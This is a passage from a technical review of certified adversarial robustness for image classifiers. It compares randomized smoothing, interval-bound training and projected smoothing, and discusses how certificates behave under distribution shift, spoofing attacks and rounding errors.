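| CAMELYON17 (tissue images from hospitals) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 13% → 33% |

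On the first three benchmarks, most of the drop in accuracy under attack comes from images that the network mislabels even without an attack. The images it still labels correctly are only slightly easier to attack. On TerraIncognita, accuracy under attack collapses, but plain accuracy collapses too, so anyone who checked a few of the network's labels would notice.

The hospital images come closest to a blind spot. They are undoubtedly valid inputs, and plain accuracy fell by only four points at the unseen hospital, but the attack's success rate on correctly labelled images more than doubled. The contrast experiment showed a stronger version of this pattern, but here the shift came from actual differences between hospitals.

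### Certified radii on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how the certificates themselves change. They trained networks for randomized smoothing and certified them on corrupted images. The figures below are average certified ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25:

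- original images: 0.461
- brightness: 0.439
- Gaussian noise: 0.448
- frost: 0.347
- fog: 0.187
- contrast: 0.137

The average radius over all 15 corruptions was 0.363, a loss of 21%, but the loss was 70% under contrast and 59% under fog. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, the average radius fell from 0.600 to 0.256, a loss of 57%. Two more elaborate training methods for smoothing gave larger radii on the original images but were just as fragile under fog and contrast.

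Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Fine detail such as grain has high frequency, and slow changes across the whole picture have low frequency. Natural images contain little high-frequency content, whereas Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally. Training on noisy images therefore reduces a network's sensitivity to fine grain much more than to slow changes. To test this, they added single-frequency patterns with an ℓ2 size of 4 to the test images. The average radius stayed high for high-frequency patterns but was always below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies.

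Part of the loss under low contrast occurs simply because the classes move closer together. At half the contrast, even an ideal classifier would have radii half as large. Brightening an image does not bring it closer to the other classes in this way, which may be why these networks lost only 5% under increased brightness.

Changing the training method helps somewhat. Sun and colleagues designed FourierMix, which alters training images at all frequencies, and combined it with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on altered and noisy copies of the same image. This raised the average radius across the 15 corruptions from 0.363 to 0.460. A simpler penalty for inconsistency between noisy copies, without FourierMix, raised it to 0.439, so most of the gain came from penalising inconsistency. Under contrast changes, the full method reached 0.220, still less than half the radius on the original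 images.

Sun and colleagues argue that the corruptions are not too difficult, because "empirically robust" networks kept high accuracy on them. This comparison seems to mix two of the measurements. Sun and colleagues chose those networks for their accuracy on corrupted images, including one trained with Kireev and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues later attacked a network trained with that method and reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, even on the original test images. The high figures must therefore be plain accuracy, so they are not evidence that empirical robustness survives the corruptions better than certified robustness does.

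Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the same corruptions of CIFAR-10, so their results can be roughly compared. Fog and contrast changes were among the most damaging corruptions for both kinds of defence. Contrast changes reduced robust accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points. For an adversarially trained network that started at 50%, this would be a 64% loss, close to the 70% loss in average certified radius. The two measures are too different to rank the defences, but these results give no reason to think that certified robustness is much more or less fragile than empirical robustness.

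### Certified radii on unseen domains

Alhamoud and colleagues report the mildest result. They certified a smoothed ResNet-50, a standard image network, on PACS, leaving one of the four styles out of training each time. Its average certified radius against pixel changes was only about 6% smaller on the unseen style. A larger network, ViT-Base, had bigger radii on the unseen styles.

This figure may hide a loss of accuracy. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their measure as the average radius "of correctly classified samples". Taken literally, that description leaves out mislabelled images, although the definition they cite counts them as zero. The plain accuracy of their ordinary PACS network fell from 94.7% to 80.2%, a relative drop of 15%. If the smoothed network lost a similar share of its accuracy, an average that counted mislabelled images as zero could fall by as little as 6% only if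 the radii on the remaining images grew.

The average also combines very different results. When photographs were the unseen style, the certified radius against shifts in the image's position was larger than on the training styles, even though photographs were the least similar to the training images by a standard measure. The networks in the attack experiments were all pretrained on ImageNet photographs before training on PACS. If the smoothed networks were pretrained the same way, photographs were not really new to them.

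Certified accuracy dropped four times as much at the unseen hospital as on PACS. If the average radius also dropped four times as much, it would have fallen by about a quarter at the hospital, similar to the average loss Sun and colleagues found on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Why most of these results look milder than the contrast shift

In the 2019 contrast experiment, the attack's success rate on MNIST rose from about 10% to 94%. The later results don't contradict this, partly because plain accuracy barely changed in 2019 either. The good scores on MNIST-C in *CTBENCH* therefore don't show how easily an attacker could fool the same networks on the same corrupted digits.

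An average radius also changes more gradually than a success rate at a fixed limit. In the contrast experiment, a modest loss of robustness looked like a collapse because it pushed the radii of so many digits just below the limit. The same loss would move far fewer images across any one limit if their radii were more spread out.

Averaging over many shifts makes the results even milder, because noise and blur resemble the changes that robust training already covers and so offset the large losses under fog and contrast. Training on several domains may also help, since a network trained on both photographs and cartoons has seen far more variety than one trained on white digits against a black background.

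### What a user sees at an unfamiliar input

None of the three accuracies can be calculated in use, because there are no labels, and an adversarially trained network gives no sign that its protection has weakened. A doctor who checked every prediction at the unseen hospital would have seen accuracy fall by only four points, although vulnerability to attack more than doubled.

With a certified network, the user can at least treat a small radius, or an abstention if the network uses smoothing, as a warning, but a wrong label can also have a large radius.

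A missing certificate is a more useful warning when it is rare for ordinary inputs. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, the best network in *CTBENCH* certified all but 0.6% of the test digits it labelled correctly, so a missing certificate was a sign of something unusual. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best network failed to certify 35% of the images it labelled correctly, so a missing certificate for a single photograph is weak evidence that the photograph is unfamiliar.

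A second certified network would rarely help with images that the first fails to certify. For 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, none of the six networks in *CTBENCH* both predicted the correct label and certified it at 8/255. If the networks had failed independently, the number would have been about 766. Some images are evidently hard for all current methods to certify.

Users of an empirical defence can also look for warnings by attacking a new input themselves and checking whether the predicted class changes, which requires no true label. A successful attack proves that the prediction is fragile, but a failed one does not prove that it is robust. For a batch of unlabelled images, Li and colleagues found that the agreement between two robust networks on attacked images could predict how much robustness survives. They tested this on only two shifts, a fresh set of CIFAR-10-style photographs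 and impulse noise.

### The price of a certificate

*CTBENCH* uses the same seven-layer network for every method, so its 2025 results can be compared closely. The table compares EDAC, a recent form of adversarial training, with the certified method that has the highest certified accuracy in each setting. TAPS propagates intervals through the first part of the network and attacks the rest. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

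| Dataset, ℓ∞ limit | Training | Plain accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.5% | 95.0% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.6% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
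| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

On MNIST, certified training is almost as accurate as empirical defences. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, its clean accuracy is 25 points lower, but its accuracy under attack is only about 6 points lower. Both kinds of training lose accuracy at larger radii. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 10 points for EDAC and almost 25 for MTL-IBP.

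The gap between empirical and certified accuracy is much wider when the best systems of any size are compared. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the record for adversarial training reported in 2026 is 74% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.8% certified accuracy for SortNet trained with generated images. Most of this 32-point gap probably comes from the larger networks and far greater computation used to set the empirical record, since the gap is only 7 points when both kinds of training use the same seven-layer network.

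Randomized smoothing is a poor choice for the ℓ∞ norm. Ordinary smoothing has to certify an ℓ2 radius of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, which requires a lot of noise. A recent smoothing method compared in *CTBENCH* reached a certified accuracy of at most 14.6% at 8/255, with 39.9% accuracy on unperturbed images.

Certified training does not have to take longer than adversarial training. At 8/255, MTL-IBP trained in about 6 hours on one graphics card and EDAC in about 36, mainly because EDAC runs many attack steps for each batch. Certification is the slow step. Certifying the 10,000 test images took about 16 hours at 8/255, or 6 seconds per image, and about 75 hours at 2/255 on a different card, or 27 seconds per image. A deployed system that certified every input would need this time for each one, and certifying an ImageNet photograph by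 smoothing takes even longer.

Faster proofs work badly on the networks with the best results. At 2/255, plain interval bounds certify only 0.6% of test images for the MTL-IBP network, compared with 64.4% for the slow verifier. For a network trained purely on interval bounds, the same bounds certify 54.2%, and plain accuracy is 67.5%. A system that has to show its user a guarantee immediately may therefore be better off with the second network, even though its plain accuracy is 11 points lower and its certified accuracy 10 points lower. For ℓ2 changes, Lipschitz networks avoid this choice because their certificates need only one forward pass.

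## Can a certificate protect a wrong answer?

A certificate can protect a wrong answer, such as the mistaken seven described earlier, because it proves only that the label stays constant. The constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues describe always gives its one class a probability of 0.75. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would therefore give every input a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34. If the task had ten equally common classes, 90% of these certificates would protect a wrong answer.

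Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not by itself show whether someone has attacked the input. Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. In their view, the only reliable warning that current methods give a user is a missing certificate.

### How far an attacker has to go

Suppose a network labels a clean image x correctly, with certified radius r(x), and labels an attacked version x′ wrongly, with certified radius r(x′). Every point in the ball around x has the right label and every point in the ball around x′ has a wrong one, so the two balls cannot overlap. It follows that

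‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r(x) + r(x′)

If both radii are 0.64, for example, the attacker must have changed the image by at least 1.28. Both certificates are true, and the attacker has moved the image out of one ball and into another. A change larger than this minimum can still be hard to see.

### Certificates for attacked images

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for image changes that produce a wrong label with a certificate, an attack they call spoofing. Their changes were smooth and altered brightness more than colour, so they were inconspicuous despite a large ℓ2 size. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled an altered photograph of a macaw as a bucket, with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the unaltered photograph.

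The less restricted of the two attacks found an adversarial example for every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
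| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

A user who trusted large radii more than small ones would have trusted the attacked CIFAR-10 images more than the genuine ones. On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii than the genuine ones at the two higher noise levels. But Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

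Networks certified with interval bounds had the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On average, about 33% of the attacked images received a certified wrong label, while only about 28% of the unaltered images received a certified correct one.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, studied whether much smaller changes would be enough. They tested three defences: a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each defence and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and certified, and they limited the ℓ2 size of the change to between 2 and 10.

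One photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. A change of size 4 gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23, whereas the earlier attack used a change of size 13.28 to reach a radius of 1.14. A change of size 4, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. Any attack would need a change of at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 to give this photograph a wrong label with a radius of 1.23.

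That radius is also the largest the procedure can certify at σ = 0.5 with the 1,000 noisy copies that Vo and colleagues used. If they used that noise level, the network gave the wrong label to every noisy copy, so nothing in the vote indicated an error.

When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the attack on the ensemble succeeded almost every time at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for the earlier attack. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with just over 20%. DensePure resisted the attack best, but at σ = 0.25 the attack still succeeded on between 30% and 100% of the images, depending on the size of the change.

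The rates for "any wrong label" overstate how often a wrong answer received a certificate, because they include abstentions. According to the extended version of *Certified but Fooled!* (2025), an attack succeeds whenever the classifier no longer certifies the original label. In a small test on 20 images with the ensemble at σ = 0.5, 35% of attacks succeeded by this measure with changes of size 2, and 90% with changes of size 10. The attacker obtained a certificate for a chosen wrong label on none of the images at size 2 and on 30% at size 10.

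Many of the failed attacks made the classifier abstain. At σ = 0.5, the single network abstained on 84% of images when the attacker aimed for a particular label with a change of size 2. An attacker could force abstentions to stop a system from working, but its users would know something was wrong.

Vo and colleagues also asked people which attack's images looked more natural, and participants chose the new attack's images 58% to 74% of the time. This comparison does not show that people would miss the difference between those images and the original photographs.

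### Why certified wrong answers exist

The attacked images lie outside the certified balls of the clean images, where robust training does little to constrain the network. This is clear for interval bounds, because training covers only changes up to a fixed limit around each training image. It is less obvious for smoothing, because the training noise is much larger than the attacks. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the change in the example above had a length of 4.

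The noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and its component along any one of them is typically about 0.5. A change of size 4 in a single direction is eight times as large, and random noise almost never produces one that large. The noisy copies of an attacked image are therefore unlike the noisy copies of the clean image that the network might have seen in training.

The input space also seems to have plenty of room for certified balls with a wrong label. Salvatore and colleagues found that the region an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class extends in nearly every direction of that space. An image deep inside such a region is far from any decision boundary and so can have a large certified radius, whether or not it belongs to the class.

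Neither attack study tested whether the altered images had left the data manifold. Many probably had, but a smoothly darkened image could look as if it had a natural shadow. That image would then be a valid input that the network misclassifies, and its certificate would look no different.

### How often are certified answers right?

Attackers search for exceptions, so their success does not show how reliable certified answers are on ordinary images. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, using four small networks that recognise ten types of German traffic sign. Accepting only answers with at least a small certified radius removed about 75% of the wrong answers but only about 11% of the right ones. In their numerical example, right answers fell from 90% to 80% of the test images, while wrong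 answers fell from 8% to 2%. This raised the share of answers that were right from about 92% to about 98%.

A certificate is therefore useful evidence of correctness on familiar images. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that predict an angle. Nearly all certified predictions were within 10° of the truth, even for methods that certified few predictions.

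This evidence weakens under distribution shift. Franco and colleagues measured how well certified radii separate right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. The table shows the results for their adversarially trained network.

| Test images | Accuracy | Right answer has the larger radius |
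|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Scaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 54.4% |

On the rescaled signs, a large radius was almost useless for telling whether an answer was correct. Even a person may be unable to read some of these signs, since a tenth of a 32-pixel image is about three pixels. But the score also fell by ten points on the rotated signs.

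Franco and colleagues also prove that ReLU networks certify almost any input far enough from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually stays in a single region. In that region, the gap between the highest score and the others normally grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, and the certified radius grows with it.

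Pixel values are bounded, which limits how far an image can be from the training data, but some networks still certify unfamiliar images readily. Franco and colleagues tested a traffic-sign network that had also been trained to give low confidence on unrelated images. When they compared random traffic signs with random CIFAR-10 photographs, the sign had the larger certified radius only 19% of the time. This may be because a certificate requires only that the same class score highest throughout the ball, even by a small margin, so a network can have low confidence and still have a stable label. Guaranteeing that unfamiliar inputs are rejected requires other methods.

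### Certificates that are false

The certificates that protected wrong answers in these experiments were still true statements about the network. Software errors can also produce false certificates, where an adversarial example exists inside the certified radius.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited such errors on an MNIST network and found adversarial examples inside the computed radius in up to 15% of attempts. For this figure, they measured the size of the change with ordinary software, which can itself involve rounding. With a strict upper bound on the size, they succeeded less often but still found violations. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues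 instead propose interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each exact value must lie.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found a more serious error in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. On a manipulated but otherwise ordinary MNIST network, the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler et al. found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The error affects networks with unusually small weights, so it does not show that earlier results from this certifier are wrong.

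Tobler and colleagues reported the bug and wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. Their verification does not cover some rounding problems. Better engineering can prevent false certificates, but a correct certifier can still certify that a wrong label is robust.

### The case for certification

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that certificates end the cycle in which researchers propose an empirical defence and others break it with a stronger attack. They prove that no attack limited to size ε, known or future, can push a classifier's accuracy below its certified accuracy at ε. The proof assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that changes of up to ε never alter the true label of a natural image.

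Certified accuracy in this theorem is an average over all natural inputs. With 10,000 test images, we can be 95% confident that the true value is no more than about 1.2 percentage points below the test-set estimate. Both the estimate and this lower bound can fail under distribution shift.

Mangal and colleagues also consider a system that abstains whenever it cannot certify an input at radius ε. If the attacker can change an image by at most ε, every label the system returns is the one the network would have given the unaltered image, and in that sense no input it accepts is an adversarial example.

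This argument rests on different assumptions from the claim that certificates do not show whether an input has been attacked, so the two only seem to conflict. Cullen and colleagues do not limit the attacker's changes to ε, and they accept that a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant when such a limit holds. Even then, the network's label for the unaltered image may be wrong.

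The practical disagreement is about whether real attackers stay within ε. Requiring a certificate at radius ε makes attacks harder. If the clean image also has a certificate at ε, an attacker must change it by at least 2ε to get a certificate for a wrong label. At ε = 0.5 the minimum change is 1, but the attacks by Vo and colleagues made changes of 2 to 10. Current certified radii on photographs are too small to force attackers to make obvious changes.

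Attackers may also measure the size of a change differently from the certificate. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph with values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees protection against changing every value by the same amount only up to 1/√150528 ≈ 0.0026, which is less than one 8-bit colour step (1/255).

Mangal and colleagues respond that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that nobody can formally define when two images have the same meaning. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks. They also doubt that more data and larger models alone will solve the problem, because adversarial examples are off-manifold almost by design and developers cannot easily sample them from natural inputs.

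They cite research linking local robustness to other benefits, including better transfer to new tasks, more interpretable predictions, and better performance on unfamiliar data. The evidence on unfamiliar data is mixed, since Alhamoud and colleagues found lower accuracy on unseen domains after adversarial training.

Certifying every input in use also requires a fast method, which is why Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz networks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a test that needs less computation. It limits the average share of inputs that the system approves even though an attack has flipped their label, but it does not prove that each approval is correct. The limit holds only if the clean inputs resemble the data used to tune the test, so it isn't guaranteed under distribution shift.

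Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has some value, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other security measures. This is a prediction, and the studies they cite on how people respond to formal guarantees are about data privacy. They have firmer evidence that publishing radii can help attackers, who then know where not to search. An attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) that used this information reduced the median size of adversarial perturbations by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

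## Can projecting inputs onto the manifold certify them against off-manifold changes?

A randomized smoothing certificate covers changes up to the same size in every direction, although most directions lead off the data manifold. If a classifier discarded the off-manifold part of each input before labelling it, its certificates could cover changes of any size in those directions. Nobody knows the exact data manifold of natural images, so most methods of this kind approximate it with a flat subspace fitted to the training images.

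Early projection defences had no proofs of robustness. Pfrommer and colleagues mention one that kept only the strongest frequency components of each image, to resist attacks that change a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues broke it in 2020 with an attack designed for it. This led Pfrommer and colleagues to look for a projection defence with certificates.

### Projected randomized smoothing

Their method starts by computing the p leading principal components of the training images. These become the columns of a matrix U, which has one row for each of the d pixel values. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Classifying an image x then takes five steps:

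1. Compute Uᵀx, a list of p numbers that gives the image's position in the retained subspace.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of these numbers.
3. Multiply the result by U to rebuild an image with d pixel values.
4. Label the rebuilt image with a network fine-tuned on such images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and return the most common label.

Steps 2 to 5 are ordinary randomized smoothing in p dimensions, so the usual formula gives a certified radius R around Uᵀx. If an attacker adds δ to the image, its projection moves by Uᵀδ, and the label cannot change while this movement is no longer than R. The certified region is therefore

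{δ : ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R}

Any perturbation δ is the sum of a part inside the retained subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Multiplying by Uᵀ preserves the length of the first part and reduces the second to zero, so only the first part counts towards R. The certified region is therefore a p-dimensional ball extended without limit along the d − p discarded directions.

Suppose an input has two coordinates and U keeps only the first, so d = 2 and p = 1. With R = 0.5, the region is a vertical strip that extends 0.5 to each side of the input. A change of (0.3, 5) stays inside the strip because its retained part is 0.3, although its length is about 5.01. A change of (0.6, 0) is much shorter but leaves the strip.

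Changes along the discarded directions cannot affect the output because the projection removes them before the image reaches the network. This protection does not depend on the noise or the vote. Discarding more components always adds directions in which the certificate has no limit, and discarding all of them would leave a constant classifier, which is certified everywhere.

### A bound on the volume

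An infinitely long region has no radius that describes its full size, so Pfrommer and colleagues measure its volume instead. They count only the part inside the cube of possible images, where each pixel value runs from −1/2 to 1/2 and the total volume is 1. The exact volume is hard to compute, but they prove that it is at least

[π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p)

The first two factors give the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius R. The last factor is a lower bound on how far the region extends along the discarded directions before it reaches the edge of the cube. The quantity t measures how close the image comes to that edge. It is the smallest value that the largest pixel magnitude can take among points with the same retained components as x. The bound requires R ≤ 1/2 − t.

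The last factor relies on Vaaler's 1979 theorem that any flat k-dimensional slice through the centre of a unit cube has a k-dimensional volume of at least 1. The slice through x usually misses the centre, so the proof uses a smaller cube around the slice's most central point, with a margin of R on every side so that the ball fits.

A larger R can lower this bound, because the last factor shrinks as the first part grows. Any radius smaller than R is also valid, so Pfrommer and colleagues choose the one that makes the bound largest:

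r = min{R, p(1 − 2t) / 2d}

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Images in both datasets have 3,072 pixel values. They compared their method with ordinary smoothing and with *ANCER* (2021), which fits a different amount of noise to each pixel and certifies an ellipsoid.

The table gives the median volume for correctly labelled images as a power of ten. The last column gives the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball with that volume.

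| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Median log₁₀ volume | Radius of a ball of equal volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | −4377 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ANCER | 87.4% | −3881 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3175 | 1.24 |
| SVHN | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | −4280 | 0.54 |
| SVHN | ANCER | 91.2% | −4031 | 0.65 |
| SVHN | Projected smoothing | 91.4% | −1578 | 4.11 |

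On CIFAR-10, projection increased the volume by 1,202 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^(1202/3072) ≈ 2.5 for each of the 3,072 dimensions. On SVHN, the factor per dimension is about 7.6. Projection lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN, though with 500 test images these are differences of only ten and six images.

ANCER's figures are optimistic because Pfrommer and colleagues left out its record of earlier inputs. ANCER chooses the noise separately for each input, so its certificates are valid only if the system keeps that record.

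They also tried a random subspace on CIFAR-10. It needed many more components to keep the images recognisable, and even with 1,500 it generally gave worse certificates than the 450 principal components. But a carefully chosen subspace does not always give better certificates than a random one. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths only selected features of network traffic. Smoothing these features certified 13 percentage points more inputs than smoothing random sets of the same size in one test, but 20 and 6 points fewer in two others.

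### What the volume leaves out

A region's volume is a poor guide to how far an attacker must move an input to get it out of the region. A strip 0.1 wide and 10 long has the same area as a square with sides of length 1, but an attacker starting at the centre needs to move the input only 0.05 to leave the strip, compared with 0.5 to leave the square.

The same applies to projected smoothing. An attacker who can choose any direction can put the whole change inside the retained subspace, where the certificate covers only a distance R. On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues found these radii very similar to those of ordinary smoothing. Their method therefore gives about the same protection as ordinary smoothing against an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 limit, and much more against one who changes mainly the discarded components.

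The certified radius R probably has very little effect on the reported volumes. Pfrommer and colleagues use t = 0.4 as a typical value for natural images, so with 450 of 3,072 components their formula never uses a radius above 450 × 0.2 / 6144 ≈ 0.015. At that radius the volume bound is about 10^−3160, close to the reported median of 10^−3175. An image with a certified radius of 0.02 would therefore get the same volume as one with a radius of 0.5.

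Volume also makes certificates for different norms hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, a smoothing method that certifies ℓ1 balls had a median volume of 10^−9573, more than 5,000 orders of magnitude below ordinary smoothing. An ℓ1 limit restricts the total size of all pixel changes, and ℓ1 balls have extremely small volumes in high dimensions. An ℓ1 certificate can still be the right one against an attacker who changes only a few pixels.

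The certified radius in the worst direction can be reported separately. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) also gives each pixel its own noise level. If pixel i has noise multiplier σᵢ and the vote gives radius R, the certificate covers every δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/σᵢ has norm at most R. The largest ordinary ball inside this region has radius R times the smallest multiplier. Adding noise to other pixels lengthens the region but doesn't widen it at its narrowest point, unless the noise also improves the vote and so raises R. Projection is the extreme case because it erases all the information along a direction, as infinite noise would.

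In a small test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked both classifiers while limiting the ℓ2 length of the change along the high-variance components. The results are easier to interpret than the volumes. The table gives accuracy under attack, with ordinary smoothing first and projected smoothing second.

| Overall attack limit | No high-variance change | High-variance change up to 0.5 | High-variance change up to 1.0 |
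|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 76%, 79% | 54%, 58% | 34%, 35% |
| 16/255 | 71%, 79% | 50%, 58% | 28%, 35% |
| 32/255 | 59%, 79% | 39%, 58% | 20%, 35% |

As the proof predicts, raising the overall limit did not reduce the projected classifier's accuracy. But a change of length 1 along the high-variance components still reduced it from 79% to 35%. Projection blocks off-manifold changes but leaves the classifier about as vulnerable as before to changes along those components.

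### Low-rank smoothing for larger radii

Projection can also enlarge the ordinary certified radius by allowing more noise. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, project the image onto an r-dimensional subspace and add noise only there. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√n in n dimensions, but only σ√r in r dimensions. The standard deviation can therefore rise by a factor of √(n/r) without making the noise longer than it was in n dimensions. If the vote stays the same, the certified radius rises by the same factor.

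On CIFAR-10 they kept 200 of the 1,024 principal components in each colour channel, which in theory allows √(1024/200) ≈ 2.3 times the baseline's noise. In practice, about half that level, only about 13% more noise than the baseline, gave the best balance between radius and accuracy. This is probably because an image's content is concentrated in its first few components, so noise spread evenly over all 200 obscures the weaker ones.

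When both methods had to reach at least 35% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, Awasthi and colleagues' classifier kept about 65% ordinary accuracy, compared with about 50% for the baseline, a smoothing method with adversarial training. At very small radii the baseline did better, because the projection itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

This classifier depends on the image only through its projection, so its certificates also extend without limit along the discarded directions. Awasthi and colleagues report ordinary radii rather than certified volume, which makes their result easier to compare with other defences. Their result is also better evidence of protection against an unrestricted ℓ2 attacker than a gain in volume would be.

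They also use projection to convert ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ ones. Without a projection, an ℓ2 radius of ε guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only ε/√n, where n is the input dimension. With a projection Π onto r of the n components, the divisor √n is replaced by the largest ℓ2 norm that Πδ can have when no coordinate of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value. This norm lies between √r and √n, or between about 14 and 32 when r is 200 and n is 1,024. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they use a fast approximate algorithm to prove an upper bound.

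The method searches for components that each involve few coordinates, to make the divisor small. Its ℓ∞ guarantees apply to an image's frequency coefficients, not directly to its pixels.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) tested similarly sparse components without smoothing or adversarial training in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. They projected MNIST digits onto 100 to 200 components and classified them with a small network. Under a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary principal components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At a limit of 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and around 70% with sparse ones. Projecting onto principal components alone therefore leaves a network easy to fool with changes inside the retained subspace.

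Their exact certificates cover only linear classifiers, so these figures are accuracies under attack. Their explanation, that sparse components make the classifier less sensitive to small changes, makes sense for ℓ∞ attacks but not for ℓ2 attacks. Projecting onto ordinary principal components never increases a change's ℓ2 norm, and sparse components of length 1 can't improve on that bound.

### Can the projection be nonlinear?

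Natural images probably lie on a curved manifold, so a nonlinear encoder could follow them more closely than a flat subspace. Suppose that an encoder e converts an image into a list of numbers and that smoothing certifies a radius R around e(x). The label then stays the same for every x′ with

‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ < R

Running the encoder is enough to check this for a particular x′, but a guarantee for all small changes needs a limit on how far any of them can move the encoder's output. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius for the image is R/L. An ordinary neural encoder can be as sensitive to small changes as the classifier it is supposed to protect, so L can be very large.

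In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) avoid this problem with an encoder built from layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1, so the radius R applies unchanged to the original image. They smoothed in latent space to save time, since the encoder runs only once per image and only the rest of the network processes every noisy copy.

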